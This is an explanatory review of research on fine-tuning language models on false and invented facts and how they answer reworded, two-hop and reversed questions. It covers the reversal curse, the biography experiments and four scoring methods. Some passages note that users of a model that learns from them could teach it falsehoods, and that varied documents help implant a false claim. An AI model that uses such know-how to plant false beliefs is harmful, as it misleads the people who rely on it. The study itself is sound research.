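# Fine-tuning language models on false facts, and how they answer related questions they never saw

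## What is trained, what is asked, and how answers are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, chooses one, and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing, and its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, come to hold a good deal of factual knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of texts, which changes the weights again. Putting a fact in the prompt, which researchers call giving it in context, does not change the weights.

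Some researchers fine-tune models on short sentences that state something untrue or invented, then ask them unseen questions, meaning questions whose wording did not occur in the fine-tuning data. A model that has stored only the wording of the sentences will fail most of these questions. The work is also of practical interest, because developers who want a deployed model to stay current must teach it new facts. But Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, point out that anyone who can talk to a model that learns from its users can also try to teach it falsehoods.

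Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Misery, author, Stephen King). According to *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023), the usual test of whether a model "knows" a fact is whether it produces the answer to various prompts that express the subject and relation.

### One false sentence and its unseen questions

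In this hypothetical, untested example, a model correctly names Stephen King, an American, as the author of the novels *Misery* and *Carrie*. It is then fine-tuned on the sentence "Misery was written by Richard Dawkins". Dawkins is a British biologist who has written many books but no novels.

| Kind of unseen question | Question | True answer | Answer if the training sentence were true |
|---|---|---|---|
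| Reworded | Who is the author of Misery? | Stephen King | Richard Dawkins |
| Reversed | Which novel did Richard Dawkins write? | None | Misery |
| Two-hop | What is the citizenship of the author of Misery? | American | British |
| About another subject | Who wrote Carrie? | Stephen King | Stephen King |

The reworded question uses new words to ask for the trained answer. The reversed question gives the trained answer and asks for the trained subject. The two-hop question requires the model to combine the new fact with an old one, that Dawkins is British. Dawkins, the item the two facts share, is the bridge entity. The *Carrie* question tests a held-out known fact, meaning one that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning and that the training data left out. The model's answer should stay the same. If it now credits Dawkins with *Carrie*, it has learned something broader than the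 trained sentence.

### What the model learns to predict

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For simplicity, let every word of the example be one token. Training goes through the sentence from left to right: after "Misery" the model should predict "was", after "Misery was" it should predict "written", and so on up to "Dawkins". The training loss measures how badly it does. For a prompt $x$ followed by $n$ target tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the loss is the average of their negative log-probabilities:

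$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[-\ln P_\theta(a_1 \mid x) - \ln P_\theta(a_2 \mid x, a_1) - \dots - \ln P_\theta(a_n \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and each term is the cost of one target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Each training step nudges the weights in the direction that lowers $L$. Suppose that before fine-tuning the model gives "Richard" a probability of 0.001 after "Misery was written by", and then gives "Dawkins" 0.2 after "Richard". With natural logarithms the two tokens cost 6.91 and 1.61, a mean of 4.26. If training lifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.99, the mean falls to 0.06. (These numbers are invented as well.)

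Experiments differ in which tokens the loss includes. When the target is the whole sentence, $x$ is empty and the loss also includes "written" and "by", which the model could already predict. Metales and Grabenheinrich compute this part of their loss on the answer alone. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) uses only the answer's first token. In the example, nearly all the new information is in "Richard", so the choice may matter less than it seems, though a whole-sentence loss also teaches the model the style of the training set.

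The loss does not measure whether the model produces "Misery" after "Dawkins", because the title always comes first in training. The reversal experiments depend on this order. The loss also has no term for the claim that King is not the author. Because probabilities must sum to one, "Stephen" must become less likely after the exact words "Misery was written by", but the formula does not require it to become less likely after other words.

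### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token in the text as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. Attention components bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP components (small two-layer networks) process each token's vector separately. The model computes its prediction from the last token's vector.

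In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a fact enters this process. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored single internal vectors to their clean values, one at a time, and checked whether the answer returned. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that recovery came from the MLP components.

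Their successors filled in the order of events. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen tokens and found three steps:

1. Early layers load the subject's last token with associations. For "Iron Man", the vector in GPT-2 pointed to words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
2. The relation ("is owned by") passes to the last token of the prompt.
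3. The last token draws the matching item out of the subject's vector, usually through attention.

Blocking the third step's link to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. So in the running example, the vector at "Misery" would accumulate attributes like "novel" and "King", and the model would retrieve the author at the last token. Fine-tuning has to change something along this path so that the model answers "Dawkins".

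This picture is simplified. Geva and colleagues studied only predictions that the model got right, and saw the attention-based readout in about 70% of them. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests on newer model families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* The subject's last token mattered in those models too, but in Qwen models early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) report in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* that fine-tuning stores a new fact in both early and late layers, and that the two copies are used to answer different questions.

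### False, fictitious, and new but true

A false fact contradicts something the model already knows, as the Dawkins sentence does. Researchers in knowledge editing, who try to change one chosen fact and leave the rest alone, call this a counterfactual. Cohen and colleagues make counterfactuals by replacing the answer with another of the same type, for example changing (France, capital, Paris) to (France, capital, London).

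A fictitious fact is about invented people or things and contradicts nothing. For example, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'."

New but true facts are too recent to appear in the model's original training data. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, found some by comparing the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Between those dates, for example, the British head of government changed from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. Such facts may fill a gap in the model's knowledge or, like the Sunak example, contradict it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, observe that when a new fact contradicts the model's knowledge, the model has no way to tell an update from a lie. Metales and Grabenheinrich quantified this by measuring how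 much less probability the original model gave a claim than its own answer. This gap separated lies about known facts from true facts about invented people fairly well, with a score (AUC) of 0.78 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.53 for separating lies from claims that the experiment counted as legitimate updates.

Experimenters like fictitious facts because a model that knows one, such as who directed "A Journey Through Time", must have learned it in fine-tuning. With real subjects, a correct answer may be left over from earlier training, and it is hard to count how often the fact occurred there. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) check this by putting each question about their invented events to a strong model that has not seen the texts. Their multiple-choice tests keep only the questions it cannot answer. *Why Pretraining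 Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar check on 2,048 facts about invented entities, in which models that had never seen the facts scored around chance. Mehri and Schütze use real places but set every sentence inside an imaginary novel, so that the model learns about a book without learning anything false about the world.

The drawback of using an invented subject, such as a made-up film director, is that no old answer competes with the new one. In the running example, the old answer "King" does compete, and the model may still give it. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common, low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights, the model still gave the outdated answer to 9.81% of reworded prompts on CounterFact. CounterFact is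 a collection by Meng and colleagues that pairs real facts with false answers.

Training on contradictions may also damage a model's knowledge of unrelated facts. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) taught small GPT-2 models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 new ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, accuracy on the first 2,000 was about 93%. When the researchers then contradicted the added facts, accuracy on the unrelated first set fell sharply, to below 60% in some runs with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Full fine-tuning also needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradicting facts.

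That result does not hold in every set-up. Metales and Grabenheinrich trained a newer model on a stream in which 30% of the claims were lies, half of them about known facts. Even without a filter against lies, the model kept 92 to 93% of the old facts they tested. Their training included a term that holds the model close to its original state, which probably explains part of the difference. The contradictions did not seem hard to learn either, since one of their models, when asked freely, stated 98% of the lies about known facts. How much a false fact disturbs existing knowledge depends heavily on the training recipe, and tests with only fictitious facts cannot settle the question.

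### Four ways to score an answer

**Exact match** counts an answer as correct only if the model's output is the expected text. Berglund and colleagues generate at temperature zero, so the model always takes the most probable next token. The score is easy to understand but strict. An abbreviated name such as "R. Dawkins" may count as wrong, and correct long answers are more likely to be marked wrong than short ones. When the question followed the trained order, their largest model scored 96.7% where the answer was a name and 50.0% where it was a description. They attribute part of that difference to the scoring.

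**Log-probability against a random name** is the log-probability of the right name after the question minus that of a name drawn at random from the fine-tuning set, averaged over many facts. A positive difference means that the model has learned something about this particular question, even if it never outputs the name. The random name comes from the same set because fine-tuning can make all the trained names more probable in every context.

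**Rank among candidate answers** is the right answer's position when a fixed list of options is ordered by probability. Feng and colleagues report the mean rank over all questions, counting the top position as 0. Others report how often the right answer comes first. Chance on that measure depends on the length of the list, and is about 6% for the 12 to 18 options that Metales and Grabenheinrich use for invented people. For real facts, they compare only the true answer and one false one. This test is easy to pass, since before any training, their model's free answers matched the expected text for only 21% of the facts it got right in this comparison.

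**A model acting as judge** reads a free answer and grades it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, for instance, had one model rate how wrong answers were from 1 to 10. A judge can accept "that would be Dawkins" where exact match would reject it. But the judge's own knowledge can also affect its grades, which is a problem when the expected answer is false. Metales and Grabenheinrich, who used judges to decide which claims a model should learn, saw judges reject updates that a supplied source supported because the updates conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. A judge scoring the Dawkins example needs to be told that "Dawkins" is the expected answer, and someone should check that it grades accordingly.

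The scores can disagree about the same model. After Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong answers, it wrote wrong answers to new questions, yet it still gave the true answer more probability when the options stood in front of it. The opposite can happen too. Here are invented probabilities for "What is the citizenship of the author of Misery?", where the answer that follows from the training sentence is "British":

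| Candidate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Canadian | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Irish | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| British | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The model answers "American" both before and after training, so exact match is zero both times. But "British" rises from rank 4 to rank 1, and its log-probability goes from 0.22 below that of "French", the random rival, to 2.17 above it. These changes don't by themselves show that the model has combined the two facts, because training on Dawkins may have made "British" likelier after any question about an author. One can test this by asking for the citizenship of the author of *Carrie* and checking whether "British" has risen there too.

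## The same fact asked in other words

A model fine-tuned on "Misery was written by Richard Dawkins" may still not answer "Richard Dawkins" when asked "Who is the author of Misery?" The question puts the title last and uses "author" instead of "written by". The model wasn't trained to answer questions in this form, so it will say "Dawkins" only if enough of what it learned from the original sentence carries over.

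A model can also learn to predict the next word from the wrong cue. Suppose the training text is "Misery came out in 1987. It was written by Richard Dawkins." The model could lower its loss by learning that "Richard Dawkins" follows "1987". It would then not answer "Richard Dawkins" to a question that leaves out the date.

### Biographies a model could recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that this happens on a large scale. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city, always in that order. Each sentence followed one of about 50 templates for its attribute. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on only these texts. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half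 of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had been trained on the biographies of this second half, but not on any questions about them.

The models predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, and full fine-tuning made their answers to the trained questions nearly perfect. On questions about the held-out people, their accuracy averaged 9.7%. Much of that came from the birth date, the only attribute that directly follows the name, where accuracy was 33%. Neither a model of 682 million weights nor 1,350 passes over the biographies solved the problem.

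Writing each biography in several ways did:

| Biographies in the training data | Accuracy on questions about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One text per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One text per person, random order | 4.4% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

To find out what had changed inside the models, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. With one text per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at every point in the biography until the word just before the employer, where it reached almost 100%. The model had tied "Meta Platforms" to all the preceding sentences together, including the person's birth date, city and university, and a question that gives only the name leaves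 those details out. With five shuffled wordings per person, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

Shuffling probably has this effect because the name is then the only thing that comes before the employer in every version. A single random order still gives the model one fixed sequence to memorise for each person, which would explain why it did not help. The result also fits the recall process that Geva and colleagues found. That process begins by adding associations to the subject's last token, and varied text makes the facts part of those associations.

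Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of 100,000 more people, each in five shuffled wordings, and fine-tuned only on questions about these added people. Accuracy on the original group, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead had no such effect.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, offer a theory of how questions about some facts can unlock others. In their simplified model, training stores each fact under particular wordings of the relation, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning on a question about one fact links the question format to that fact's wordings, and other facts stored under the same wordings become reachable too. A simple count shows why several wordings per fact help. If there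 are $R$ wordings in total, each fact appears in $K$ of them at random, and fine-tuning includes $N$ facts, then the chance that a given wording never gets linked is

$$\left(1-\frac{K}{R}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-NK/R}$$

With 50 wordings and 50 facts, the chance that a given wording is never used is 36% if each fact has one wording and 0.5% if it has five. But unused wordings cannot explain the failure in Allen-Zhu and Li. Their question set covered 50,000 people with only about 50 wordings per attribute, so every wording must have appeared many times. Xu and Chen's sentences each contain a single fact, so there are no earlier attributes for the model to tie the answer to.

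### Mixing questions with statements

Training on statements and questions at the same time is an alternative to rewriting the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from the start on everyone's biographies mixed with questions about half of the people, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. The models first learned the answers from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which the researchers compare to studying for a test from past exams.

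Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with models already trained on English text, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They invented 10,000 people and wrote questions about half of them. Two-stage training used the biographies first and then the questions, while mixed training shuffled them together. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's 9.7% as the two-stage result, but their own models scored higher. In a shorter paper of the same title (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.9% on held-out people after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training. Pythia, an older model of similar size, scored 10.5% and 48.9%. Llama could still complete at least 97% of the biographical statements after either kind of training, so it had not forgotten them.

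After two-stage training, Llama was less accurate on attributes that came later in the biography: 79% for the birth date, 48% for the birth city, 22% for the university, 19% for the job and 16% for the employer. Blood type came last and reached 31%, but there are only eight blood types to guess from. For one attribute, the internal vectors from the biography and from the question matched closely for 76% of people after mixed training and for 20% after two-stage training. The researchers think this is because mixed training has to lower both losses with the same weights, which pushes the two vectors together. When they cut the biography down to the one relevant sentence, most of the mismatch disappeared, so the long text before the fact did more harm than the change from statement to question. Mixed training also ran for about 10,600 updates, against 7,200 for two-stage training, which may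 explain part of its advantage.

### The words just before the answer

Models can fail to recall facts learned from short sentences too when the prompt is worded differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023, on 1,000 invented facts of the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never correctly completed the list entry "- Capital of X:", even when trained four times as long.

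Another copy of the model received identical training on these facts after first seeing 1,000 other countries in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B." This copy completed the list entry 97.7% of the time, although its training had not included the dash at the start. It had learned from the first stage how to complete an entry after a colon, and this carried over even when the earlier facts were false or about something other than capitals. Accuracy on the list entry was still 64% when the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, and 90% when it taught currencies instead.

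Jang and colleagues also showed that the first model already contained the facts. When they replaced the internal vector at the last token of the list prompt with the one from a prompt that worked, accuracy rose from 0 to 96%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the working prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. Ending the list prompt in "is" raised accuracy nearly as much as the first swap, while adding thirty unrelated tokens before the prompt made no difference.

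A score of zero is extreme, however. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, got 60% on the list form without any help, probably because its original training data included many such lists. *User as Engram* (2026) stores facts about a user as small local changes to the weights. After a fact was stored under one phrasing, the model recalled it for half of 20 reworded prompts, mainly those that ended in the same words as the stored phrasing. Storing the fact under all five test phrasings made every one work, but this no longer tested the model on new phrasings.

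### Learning by rote first

If the trouble lies in the link between a question and a stored fact, a model should be able to store the facts first and learn the link later. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, call this "memorize-then-generalize". They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on lines such as "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", where X stands for a meaningless token. Then they fine-tuned it on a few of the same pairs with a real question, "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

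For the relation "author", the researchers trained the model on 100 invented facts for 20 passes, then on 50 of them once more with a single meaningful prompt. When asked about the other 50 in new phrasings, the model answered 98% correctly. Accuracy was still 76% when the second phase used only one fact with one prompt, repeated eight times. With three passes in the first phase instead of 20, the 50-fact version reached only 35%.

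This is also two-stage training, but it works, unlike the training on biographies. This is probably because only the name and X come before the answer, and X is the same for every fact of its kind. In the second phase, the model therefore has to learn only one link, from the question to X, for all those facts. Wu and colleagues did find that the model's internal vectors for X moved closer to those for the meaningful prompts. With ten phrasings, ordinary fine-tuning could match the method's accuracy of about 90%, but it needed twice as many training tokens.

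The link is weaker than the accuracies suggest. Averaged over five relations, the probability of the right answer under new phrasings was only 0.17 after one pass of the second phase. The link also doesn't always preserve the meaning of the facts. When Wu and colleagues followed the memorised mother–child pairs with questions about who was abusing whom, the model answered with the same names.

### Format, numbers and quantity

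In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, on 259 Wikipedia articles about that year's weather and sport. After 40 passes through the articles, the model correctly answered 11% of questions about them. A typical question was about the heat index in a Philippine town on a certain day.

To find out why, they trained nearly 700 more models while varying the format of the text, the kind of information, the number of facts and the test. Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text in every format. They kept only questions that the model answered five times out of five when it had the information in context. Several of their findings bear on the 11%:

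- Question-and-answer pairs worked much better than articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article.
- Numbers were harder than categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the figure, for example 912 donors instead of 578.
- Accuracy fell steadily between 20 and 4,000 facts, although the amount of training text grew in proportion.
- Models made poor use of a new fact within a longer chain of reasoning, even after training on examples of such reasoning.

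Whether the facts were about real or invented things made little difference. The Wikipedia test had combined the worst conditions: long articles, hundreds of facts and many exact figures.

*Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared training formats using 126 facts about events of 2024. Five models correctly answered 45 to 61% of reworded questions after training on question-and-answer pairs and 21 to 40% after fill-in-the-blank exercises. Training on translation from French gave 12 to 22%, and training on conversion to JSON, a structured data format, gave 7 to 29%. Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to how deeply a task makes the model process the content. A simpler explanation is that the prompts for translation and conversion already contain the fact, so the model can copy it and has little need to store it. The test also resembled the question-and-answer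 training most closely. Within the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose from 38% at 1.5 billion weights to 72% at 72 billion. But the five models trained on question-and-answer pairs answered only 21 to 30% of questions that applied a fact in a broader setting.

### Text that implies a fact

A model trained on statements of a fact can easily learn that two names occur together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested for this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", using ten templates per fact. The models then gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

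A second set of texts implied the fact without stating it. Each passage listed the colours of several cities, including "Copperton is colored in green", and ended with the statement that the capital of Andoria was colored in green. To predict the last word, the model had to identify the capital. Models trained on these passages did distinguish "is" from "is not".

Llama 3 8B scored 100% on direct questions after training on either kind of text. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 58% after the statements and 99% after the implicit passages. When it had to use a fact, for instance to say which of two cities' famous animals runs faster, it scored 65% after the statements and 84% after the implicit passages. The statements affected recall mostly through changes to the middle layers, and the implicit passages mostly through changes to the lowest third. The experiment used only 20 pairs of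 facts, so it is unclear how well the method would work with thousands.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a similar weakness in two Qwen3 models. When trained on one repeated statement of a fact, they scored lower on questions that applied the fact or combined it with others than when trained on restatements, questions and implications. After training on the repeated statement, their answers were often roughly right, since they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading.

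### What separates the successes from the failures

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (June 2026), Porwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but most of these were close to training questions, with an average similarity of 0.89 (1 means identical). The grading also took into account the answer to the nearest training question.

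The researchers then tested 39 names of functions and parameters from the library, 23 that made their purpose clear, such as "cancel_job", and 16 that did not, such as "full_balance_dataset". The model could describe 20 of the first group and three of the second. Given the description and asked for the name, it produced nine of the 20 and none of the three. The reported 0% retrieval for uncommon names is therefore based on three cases, and the model had to produce the name from the description, a direction in which models often fail for other reasons. The nine successes don't show much learning either, because when the right name was placed among four similar ones, the model picked it in one case out of nine, which is worse than guessing. Four passes over the data may have been too few, since Wu and colleagues' model did poorly after three.

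The experiments suggest that a model can answer a reworded question when training has tied the answer to the subject and the relation, because every rewording still contains those. Shuffled biographies, mixed training and the rote token each create this tie. A model trained on a single fixed text can instead tie the answer to an earlier date or a final "is", which a new question may leave out. The model must also know how to answer that form of question, but it can learn this from other facts. Current models have seen questions of every kind, so Allen-Zhu and Li's near-zero scores are a poor guide to fine-tuning one on a short sentence. The model will often answer a plain rewording correctly, but exact figures, large sets of facts and questions that require using a fact are harder.

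Nearly all of this evidence concerns invented or recent facts, where no old answer such as "King" competes with the new one. The training data states that King wrote *Misery* in many wordings and orders, which makes that fact easy for the model to recall. The Dawkins claim appears in only one wording. The model would plausibly say "Dawkins" when the prompt resembles the training sentence and "King" when it doesn't. This may be one reason researchers who want a model to accept a false claim train it on many varied documents. A direct test would give false and fictitious facts the same number of wordings in training, then compare how often the model gives the trained answer when the question is worded in a new way.

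## The same fact asked backwards

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the false statement "Misery was written by Richard Dawkins" and then answers "Who wrote *Misery*?" with "Richard Dawkins". The reversed question is "Which novel did Richard Dawkins write?" For a person, both questions test the same knowledge, but models that generate text from left to right usually fail the reversed one, even when they answer the first perfectly. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse.

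Their main experiment used fictitious facts, each pairing a celebrity's name with a description. One group of 30 facts always put the name first, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington and "A Journey Through Time". Another 30 put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A third group stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences work both ways. With 30 paraphrases of every fact in each order, the data came to 3,600 documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and tested it on the first two groups with ten new wordings per fact. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows:

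| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Changing the model size or adding more data didn't help. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a Llama model with 7 billion weights failed in the same way, and the smallest GPT-3 still scored zero on reversed questions after training on 40,000 documents. Order also mattered when Llama models learned instructions. They later answered over 80% of the questions correctly if the instructions had put each question before its answer, but less than 7% if the answer came first.

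Facts from a model's original training show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but did not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people.

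### A name unrelated to the question

To check whether models that scored zero had partial knowledge of the answer, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs. In one run of the largest model, the right name averaged −10.47 and the random one −10.28. The model still produces a name that looks like a correct answer, but if it says "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", this is no evidence that Hawthorne directed it.

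Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared the probability of the right name with those of three other celebrities' names, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored near that level before fine-tuning and near zero afterwards. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model always gave higher probability to names that had come at the end of training sentences than to the right name, which had only come at the start. A score below chance therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned which name is right. The same preference may explain why the right name was slightly less probable than the random one in 11 of Berglund and colleagues' 12 runs.

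The models could make the inference itself. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, with three worked examples, almost every version of GPT-3 reversed it correctly 100% of the time. The models failed only when they had to retrieve the fact from their weights.

### What the loss leaves untrained

Training a model on "$A$ is $B$", where $A$ is the subject and $B$ is the answer, raises the probability of $B$ after $A$. It does this by changing what the model's layers add to the vector at $A$, so that the model can read $B$ out of that vector. This fits the recall process that Geva and colleagues described. To answer the reversed question, the model must read $A$ out of the vector at $B$. But the loss never measures how well the model predicts $A$ from $B$, because $A$ always comes first in the training text. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" for this reason.

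One might object that the two directions are mathematically linked. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

so anyone who knows the right-hand side can work out the left. A language model doesn't do this calculation, however. Nor does Bayes' rule force its answers to agree, because "A is B" and "B is A" are two different strings, and a model can consistently give one a high probability and the other a low one.

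Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove the point for a very small left-to-right model. In its simplest form, the model has a table $Y$ in which the entry $Y_{v,x}$ is the score of token $v$ as the next token after $x$. All entries start at zero. For the training sequence "A B", the gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{v,A}} = P(v \mid A) - \mathbf{1}[v = B], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{v,B}} = 0$$

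where $\mathbf{1}[v=B]$ is 1 for the token $B$ and 0 for all others. Each step raises the score of $B$ after $A$ and lowers the scores of its rivals, so $P(B \mid A)$ approaches 1. The column for $B$ never changes. However long training lasts, $P(A \mid B)$ stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, which is 0.002% for 50,000 tokens.

A real model doesn't start from zero, and its tokens share most of their weights, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it. But the proof does predict the result Berglund and colleagues measured, where the correct name was no more probable than any other.

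### The identity bridge

Training on reversed sentences is the obvious remedy if the reverse direction gets no training signal. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, ask whether a model can learn the reverse direction without such sentences. They analyse a one-layer transformer that receives a person and a relation, such as "Alice, husband", and scores every name. Its trainable part amounts to a matrix with one block of weights from wives to husbands and another from husbands to wives. The relation raises or lowers the scores of all wives or all husbands together, so only these blocks can pick out an individual.

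Many matrices would fit the training facts. Ma and colleagues use an earlier result that gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that favours simple structure. They prove that after training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar facts, the block of the matrix that maps husbands to wives stays at zero, so when asked for Bob's wife, the model gives Alice the same score as every other wife.

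Their remedy adds sentences that map each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who married whom. A simplified example with one couple shows why they can still help. Let the columns stand for the name in the question (wife, then husband), the rows for the name in the answer, and $x$ for the missing link from husband to wife:

$$W_{\text{facts only}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{with identities}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

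The nuclear norm of the left matrix is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x = 0$. The nuclear norm of the right matrix is $\sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2|1 - x|}$, which falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$. So once the data includes the identities, the matrix that fits it with the smallest nuclear norm also contains the reverse link. Ma and colleagues prove that in their full model the correct wife then scores higher than every other name.

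The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the inverse relation is built into the model from the start. In practice, when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly paired couples, adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The model learned to copy the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to about 50% when the training data instead asked for "the wife of Alice's husband", with the answer "Alice", and repeated each original fact six times.

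This is far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 wives. But the added question about Alice's husband comes close to stating the reversed fact, and it trains the model to give "Alice" as an answer, which ordinary training on the facts never does. The method's accuracy also depends heavily on the setup. It was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long. It ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training.

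### Order or meaning

A model might also fail reversed questions because it hasn't learned that "son of" is the inverse of "father of". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this cause from the effect of order in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text included both statements in each pair, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For others, it included only the first.

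The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to understand the inverse relation but keeps the trained order, with A first and B as the answer. In the best set-ups, the models got over 95% of such questions right. Accuracy was far lower on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same word as the training sentence but reverses the order. Symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to understand, showed the same gap. The models had learned what the relations mean but still could not get from B to A when trained on only one order. The gap nearly disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the order test on a model with ordinary prior training, so the result may not fully hold for larger models.

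Multiple-choice tests support the same conclusion. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' facts, then gave them a description and four names to choose from. Models trained on facts with the name first almost never produced the right name without the list, but picked it from the list 65 to 78% of the time. Models trained with the description first could produce the name without the list, but picked it from the list only 22 to 31% of the time, about chance.

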